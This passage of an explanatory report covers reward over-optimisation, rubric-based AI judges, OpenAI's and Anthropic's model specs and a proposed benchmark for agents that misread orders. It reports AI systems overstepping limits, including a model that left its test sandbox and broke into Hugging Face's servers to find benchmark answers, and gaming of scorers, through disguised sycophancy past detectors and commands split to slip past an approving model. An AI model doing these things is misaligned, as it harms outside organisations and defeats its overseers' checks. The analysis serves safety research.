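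or 0 if that is negative. Here m₁ is the average of e^(sr) over the reference policy's agreeing answers, and m₀ is the same average over its correcting answers. This penalty is just large enough to keep optimisation from increasing the share of answers that agree. Among all policies that meet this condition, the result is the one closest in KL divergence to the policy that ordinary RLHF would have produced. It changes the balance between agreeing and correcting answers but leaves the relative probabilities within each group alone.

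The right penalty depends on how hard the developer optimises. In the earlier example, every agreeing answer scored 1, while one correcting answer in a hundred scored 5 and the rest scored 0. The formula gives a penalty of 0.79 at s = 0.5 and 0.09 at s = 1. At s = 2 it gives none, because the few excellent corrections already outweigh the agreeing answers. Calculating a separate penalty for every prompt would take too much computation, so Shapira and colleagues suggest a single one for all prompts with false beliefs. This keeps sycophancy from rising on average, although it may still rise on some prompts. Neither kind of penalty removes the sycophancy already in the reference policy.

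Unlike the other remedies, this one addresses the judgement gap, because it overrides a preference that labellers really have. It works only for biases that someone has already identified and built a way to detect, since without a measure of the bias there is nothing to put in place of A in the formula. OpenAI, for example, had no launch test for sycophancy before the GPT-4o update of April 2025.

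The detector might be a language model acting as a judge, a small classifier, or a simple test applied to the policy's internal activations. In each case, it becomes part of what the policy optimises against. An answer can endorse a belief without stating agreement, such as by mentioning only the facts that support it. Suppose 2% of answers do this and the detector misses them, while a one-point penalty exactly cancels the advantage of open agreement. These disguised answers would grow to 29% of the total at s = 3 and 75% at s = 5, while the measured rate of sycophancy would fall.

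Shapira and colleagues did not test their penalty, but they cite a 2024 experiment in which Papadatos and Freedman reduced sycophancy under best-of-n sampling by subtracting an agreement signal from the reward. Nobody has measured whether the calculated penalty preserves more of RLHF's other benefits than a rougher one would.

### The remedies compared

| Remedy | Gap addressed | Evidence | Cost |
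|---|---|---|---|
| Early stopping or a KL penalty | Closes neither, but limits the harm from both | The penalty gave no better gold reward at a given divergence in the 2022 test | Possible gains from further training, and quality checks to find the peak |
| Ensembles | Prediction gap | Below ordinary training in a 2026 benchmark; taking the lowest score helped with larger reward models | Training and running several reward models |
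| Pessimistic best-of-n, or a random choice from the top fraction | Prediction gap | Proofs of a floor on quality as n grows; the pessimistic rule held steady on mathematics problems | Many samples per answer, and excellent answers that are very rare |
| Regret-limiting training | Prediction gap | Peak 13% above GRPO in one benchmark with small models | Little computing, but a better judge for tuning |
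| Fresh labels | Prediction gap | Clear gains for about three rounds in simulation, then little more | Repeated human labelling and retraining |
| Agreement penalty | Judgement gap, for one named bias | A proof, and a best-of-n experiment with a similar penalty | A reliable detector that withstands optimisation |

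## Stated and inferred instructions in present-day assistants

Most remedies for over-optimisation try to correct a reward model that researchers have fitted to people's choices. Developers can instead write down what a good answer should do and have a language model judge answers against that text. The judge still has to predict what the people who wrote the text would say about an answer they have never seen. Assistants also have to predict what users want, because a user who types a short instruction leaves most of it unsaid, and the assistant has to infer the rest or ask.

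### AI judges and written rubrics

A developer who uses an AI judge begins with a principle, such as "a summary should tell readers what they are committing to". For each training prompt, the developer or another model turns the principle into a rubric, a list of criteria each worth a set number of points. The judge reads the prompt, the answer and the rubric, decides which criteria the answer meets, and adds up the points. In training, this total replaces the reward model's score.

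For the two contract summaries compared earlier, a rubric might give 3 points for stating the penalty for early termination, 2 for stating the payments and 1 for reading smoothly. The smooth summary that omits the penalty gets 3 points, and the clumsy but complete one gets 5, which reverses the labeller's choice.

A rubric can narrow the judgement gap wherever its author knows something that labellers tend to overlook. It also avoids some false generalisations, such as a learned preference for long answers, because it need not mention length. If developers find a mistake in a criterion, they can rewrite it without collecting new comparisons. A judge that understands ordinary language will also usually reject an absurdly literal reading of a principle, which a simple formula cannot do.

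The rubric can still be incomplete. If its author forgets the penalty clause, the smooth summary gets 3 points and the complete one gets 2, so training favours the omission however well the judge applies the rubric. The judge can also misapply a good rubric. If the policy writes that leaving early costs $100 when the contract's penalty is $1,000, a judge without access to the contract will award the 3 points. A judge with access could still miss the error, because it has to find the clause and compare the figures.

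The danger grows with the policy's ability. A policy more capable than its judge can produce answers whose faults the judge cannot detect, and training will reinforce those answers because they score as well as correct ones. In the mathematics experiment by Kenton and colleagues, for example, a weaker judge's approval kept rising after the solutions' accuracy had peaked. A stronger judge would postpone the problem, but a developer training its most capable model may not have one.

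OpenAI explains on its alignment blog how it checks rubrics before relying on them. Staff wrote hypothetical responses to each prompt, and people labelled them as complying or not complying with the company's published rules. A candidate rubric then had to reproduce those labels. When it did not, reviewers looked for the cause, which could be the rubric, the AI grader's reading of it, or the human label. Allowing for errors in the human label is useful because tests of reward models often treat the labels as correct by definition.

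OpenAI uses these rubrics to measure how well finished models follow its rules. A developer who trained a policy against the same rubrics would have less reason to trust the check. The hypothetical responses only show how the grader treats answers that people thought of in advance, and a policy in training may find other kinds.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic publish about intent

The principles behind such rubrics increasingly come from model specifications, which are public documents describing how a developer wants its models to behave. Kembery, Lambert and colleagues (2026) observe in *Emerging International Best Practices for AI Model Specs* that frontier developers around the world have begun to publish these documents, but that little independent guidance exists on how to write them.

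OpenAI describes how its models should behave in a document called the Model Spec. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*, reports that the version of 29 October 2026 is organised around faithfulness to human intent, minimising harm, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. OpenAI treats the first as the foundation, and wants its model, GPT, to understand what people want instead of following their instructions word for word. In *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, OpenAI justifies this by saying that more capable models take more consequential actions and meet situations that their instructions don't address.

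In the previous year's version, OpenAI (2025) already addressed misunderstood instructions with the example of an assistant that is told to "clean up my desktop" and deletes all the files. OpenAI told assistants to work out which actions depend heavily on their assumptions about the user's goals, and to ask questions where appropriate. But *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, which covers an earlier 2025 version, lists stating assumptions and asking clarifying questions as only a guideline, a default that context alone can override.

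The 2026 version of the Model Spec discusses predicted judgements in more depth. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, quotes a passage in which OpenAI rejects two extremes. A model that follows its instructions only literally, or optimises for immediate approval, is least useful in cases its users did not foresee. At the other extreme, a model that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants" replaces that person's judgement with its own. OpenAI therefore wants GPT to consider how a user might respond to relevant information or more time to think, and to raise those considerations with the user. GPT must not treat "its prediction of what the user might eventually decide" as the user's actual decision.

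OpenAI's example is an angry email that the user may later regret sending. GPT can point this out and help the user think it over. A system built on Christiano's counterfactual loop might go further by predicting the judgement the user would reach after reflection and holding the email back if that judgement was "don't send it". OpenAI accepts the prediction as a reason for GPT to speak up, but not as an instruction. According to Mowshowitz, GPT should also check with the user when it sees an opportunity they might want, whereas a pseudo-genie would go ahead without asking.

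Assistants still rely heavily on prediction to carry out instructions. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) describes a new subsection on using past conversations, memories and other context as evidence of what a user intends. In Mowshowitz's summary, GPT should adjust to this history without overgeneralising from it or overriding the details of a request. For instance, if a user has always chosen the cheapest flight, the assistant has reason to list cheap flights first, but not to ignore a request for a direct one.

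Two changes concern side effects, meaning the effects of an action beyond what the user asked for. OpenAI moved the rule about controlling and reporting them from the highest level of its hierarchy, which nobody can override, to a level that a user can explicitly override. It also told GPT to treat side effects as real even when a task looks like a simulation or a test, unless explicitly instructed otherwise. This addresses a mild form of the problem of an AI believing it is in a simulation, because GPT is supposed to act carefully whatever it believes. Mowshowitz finds it odd that the second change doesn't also cover the effects the user asked for.

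Anthropic's equivalent is a constitution for its model, Claude. *Claude's new constitution* (2026) calls the document "a crucial part of our model training process" and says that it sets out Anthropic's intentions and the reasons for them. The constitution covers Claude's values and the kind of entity Anthropic wants Claude to be. Mowshowitz contrasts this emphasis on character and virtue with the Model Spec's principles and rules of action, and thinks the October update widened the difference.

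The two approaches probably fail in different places. An outsider can test whether a model follows a rule against acting on predicted decisions by constructing cases and counting violations. Reasons and character may guide a model better in cases that no rule covers, but they leave more to the model's judgement about when a guess is good enough. Rules also need good examples, and Mowshowitz complains that many of the new examples in the Model Spec have obvious answers, so they don't show what OpenAI wants in difficult cases.

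OpenAI says that its models "do not yet fully reflect" the Model Spec, and Anthropic warns that Claude's outputs might not always match the constitution's ideals. *SpecEval* (2025), an independent study, tested 16 models from six developers against more than 100 statements from developers' published documents. It generated prompts aimed at each statement and used language models to judge the responses. It found gaps in consistency of up to 20%. In one case, GPT-4.1 broke a rule about being "rationally optimistic" by giving a user unrealistic guarantees. The tested models are now old, and some of the gap may come from the judges' mistakes.

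### One order, four responses

Suppose a user who pays $40 a month tells an assistant, "Save money on my phone plan." The assistant finds another network that charges $25, offers enough data and lets the user keep their number. It estimates a 10% chance that the user would object to changing networks, perhaps because the new network has no signal somewhere they often go.

| Response | What the assistant does | Saving in a year | Main risk |
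|---|---|---|---|
| Literal | Cancels the plan | $480 | The owner has no phone service |
| Inferred | Switches to the $25 plan | $180 | The owner would have objected |
| Asking first | Describes the $25 plan and waits for an answer | $180 if the owner agrees | The question wastes the owner's time, or leaves out what matters |
| Declining | Changes nothing and explains why | $0 | The owner keeps overpaying |

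The literal response saves the most money, so a system that searched for the largest saving would choose it, even if it estimated the savings more accurately.

Whether to ask depends on what a mistake would cost. Let p be the chance that the owner would object, L the loss if the assistant switches anyway, and c the cost of answering a question. If an objection leads the assistant to change nothing, asking is better than switching at once when

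p × L > c.

Suppose an assistant is 90% sure that its owner wants a switch worth $180. Undoing an unwanted switch would cost $300 in fees and trouble, and answering a question would take $2 worth of the owner's time. Switching at once has an expected value of 0.9 × 180 − 0.1 × 300, or $132, but asking first raises it to 0.9 × 180 − 2, or $160. If the assistant is instead 90% sure whether the owner wants bills by post or by email, and a wrong guess would cost $5 to put right, asking costs $2 and saves only 50 cents on average, so a sensible assistant would guess.

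This calculation assumes that the owner's answer settles the matter. But an owner may well say yes to "Shall I switch you to a cheaper plan?" without realising that it means changing networks. The assistant still has to predict what the owner would care about in order to ask a good question, so asking reduces its dependence on prediction but doesn't remove it. The calculation also depends on the estimate of p, the chance of an objection. An assistant that wrongly puts p at 0.5% will expect a loss of only $1.50 and won't ask.

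The assistant should decline if the only way left to save money would wrong somebody else, such as tricking another person into paying the bill, but not merely because it thinks a plan is unwise. According to Mowshowitz, OpenAI wants the AI to warn people about a bad decision and then let them make it. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* gives a related reason for restraint, which is that the company would be making very broad moral judgements if it trained models to choose which instructions to obey by its own view of what is good for society.

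### A measure of the gap between words and meaning

The phone plan is an example from Schneier and Raghavan's *Why AI Needs a “Genie Coefficient”* (2026), which proposes measuring how often AI agents do something their users didn't mean. The name is a pun on the Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality. The test is whether the agent did what a reasonable person would have taken the request to mean, which is the standard courts apply to people.

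Schneier and Raghavan distinguish two ways to fail. A "Dionysus" genie, named after the god who granted King Midas the golden touch, follows the literal request but produces something the user never wanted, like the cancelled plan. A "golem" genie achieves what the user wanted but does damage along the way. Asked to book a seat on a sold-out flight, it might break into the airline's database and force a reservation. A single task can go wrong in both ways. Ordinary errors, such as fetching the second quarter's figures when asked for the third's, don't count as genie behaviour.

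To test for this, researchers would build tasks that contain a tempting misreading or a forbidden shortcut, and run them in a sealed copy of a real system with tools the agent could misuse. Some tasks would have no honest solution. Researchers could also give the same instruction in several contexts where a reasonable person would act differently. For example, "Save money on my phone plan" might mean cancelling the plan if the user has just said that they have a work phone and never use their own.

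Schneier and Raghavan want the score to reflect an agent's worst behaviour. If an agent takes the shortcut in 5% of attempts, its average looks good, but over ten attempts at each task it will take the shortcut at least once on about 40% of tasks. They would also weight failures by the harm they cause, so an agent that makes ten mistakes costing $5 each would score higher than one that makes a single $2,000 mistake. The benchmark must also reward completing tasks, because an agent could otherwise earn a perfect score by refusing every order or asking endless questions.

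They would test each model in several harnesses, the ordinary software that gives a model its tools and sets how much it can do without asking for approval. A model that behaves well when it has to confirm each payment might behave badly when it doesn't, so comparing harnesses would show which limits help.

This is still a proposal, and no system has been scored. Because the test relies on what a reasonable person would want, it covers errors that anybody would recognise but misses those that depend on facts about the user. An agent that switched networks might pass because most people would be pleased, yet still leave this owner without a signal. According to a second essay about the idea on Schneier on Security, companies are likely to compete for good scores. If they train their agents on the benchmark, the score becomes a proxy that the agents can learn to satisfy, as happens with reward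 models, and some may learn to recognise the traps.

Readers of the essays also raised practical objections. One doubted that testers could keep a capable agent inside a sealed system. Another rejected the suggestion that the AI, not the user, is at fault when an agent violates the reasonable meaning of an order. That reader thought people who choose to rely on tools they know are unreliable should be responsible for the results.

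### Agents that exceed their orders

The worry about sealed systems comes from a July 2026 test in which OpenAI ran an unreleased model on a benchmark for hacking skills. The model's usual safety filters were off, and the test environment was supposed to have no internet access. According to Schneier on Security, the model reached the internet, inferred that the answers might be on the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, and broke in using stolen credentials and unknown security flaws. Nobody had told it to do this. It was pursuing a high score, which makes it a golem in Schneier and Raghavan's terms.

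Anthropic then searched its records of 141,006 test runs in which Claude could have reached the internet, according to a news report that a reader quotes under the same essay on Schneier on Security. It found three incidents in which a model had gained unauthorised access to an outside organisation's systems, or about one in 47,000 runs. This rate covers only one severe kind of overreach, and it can't be assumed to hold in everyday use, where agents do different work under different safeguards.

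Smaller cases are harder to count because people disagree about whether they are faults. Schneier and Raghavan describe two days that the AI researcher Simon Willison spent with Anthropic's Fable model. Willison asked it to track down a stray scroll bar in a web application. It opened browsers, wrote a screenshot tool, built a page that reproduced the bug, started a local web server to collect measurements, and found the bug. Willison called the model "relentlessly proactive", which could be praise or criticism depending on what else the agent might have accessed or changed.

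Schneier on Security reports that the Chinese developer Moonshot has warned of the same tendency in one of its models, which may "make unexpected decisions on the user's behalf". This behaviour is close to that of a pseudo-genie whose predictions are poor.

### When a model grants permission

Developers can limit such surprises by making an agent ask before it does anything risky, but the user soon has many requests to answer. A developer could have a second model handle the routine ones by predicting whether the user would approve them. It would grant permission when it was confident the user would approve, and pass the other requests to the user. This arrangement is a partial pseudo-genie because the user has stated the order, but many of the permissions needed to carry it out are only predicted.

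Suppose a coding agent makes 200 requests a day and the user would refuse one of them. If the approving model catches 90% of such requests, it will wrongly grant one about every ten days. A person who had to answer all 200 might do no better, since tired overseers tend to approve quickly. To check the model, the developer could also send the user a random 2% of requests, or four a day. As in the counterfactual loop, rare mistakes would seldom appear in the sample, which would include a wrongly granted request about once in 500 days. The sample would be more useful if it included a larger share of the requests whose effects are hard to undo.

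The approving model, like Christiano's classifier for objectionable instructions, is reliable only if the agent does not learn to get round it, for instance by splitting a risky command into harmless-looking parts. Mowshowitz reports that, under a related rule in the new Model Spec, GPT should not evade a restriction by delegating the forbidden step or taking it indirectly.

### How today's assistants differ from a pseudo-genie

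Today's assistants normally wait for instructions. If its owner's phone contract were about to renew at a higher price, a pseudo-genie would switch the contract without being asked. An assistant that follows OpenAI's current rules would mention the renewal and let the owner decide.

Today's assistants also learned to interpret orders differently. Developers trained them to score well with reward models, AI judges or automatic tests, not just to match what an overseer says. OpenAI has publicly committed to optimising responses for the user's benefit and not for revenue, but training still needs a scorer to measure that benefit, and the scorer can be wrong.

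Training against a scorer could change how often an assistant asks a question before acting. Suppose that, before training, an assistant asks first in 30% of ambiguous cases and acts at once in the rest, and that the scorer gives a finished job half a point more than a question. Under the e^(r/β) rule, the share of cases in which it asks falls to 14% at β = 0.5 and to 0.3% at β = 0.1. The assistant might understand its users as well as before, correctly estimate that one in ten would object, and still go ahead. If the scorer instead deducted points whenever an assistant acted on a guess, training would make it ask more often, and a large enough deduction would make it ask even about trivial choices, such as whether its owner wanted bills by post or by email.
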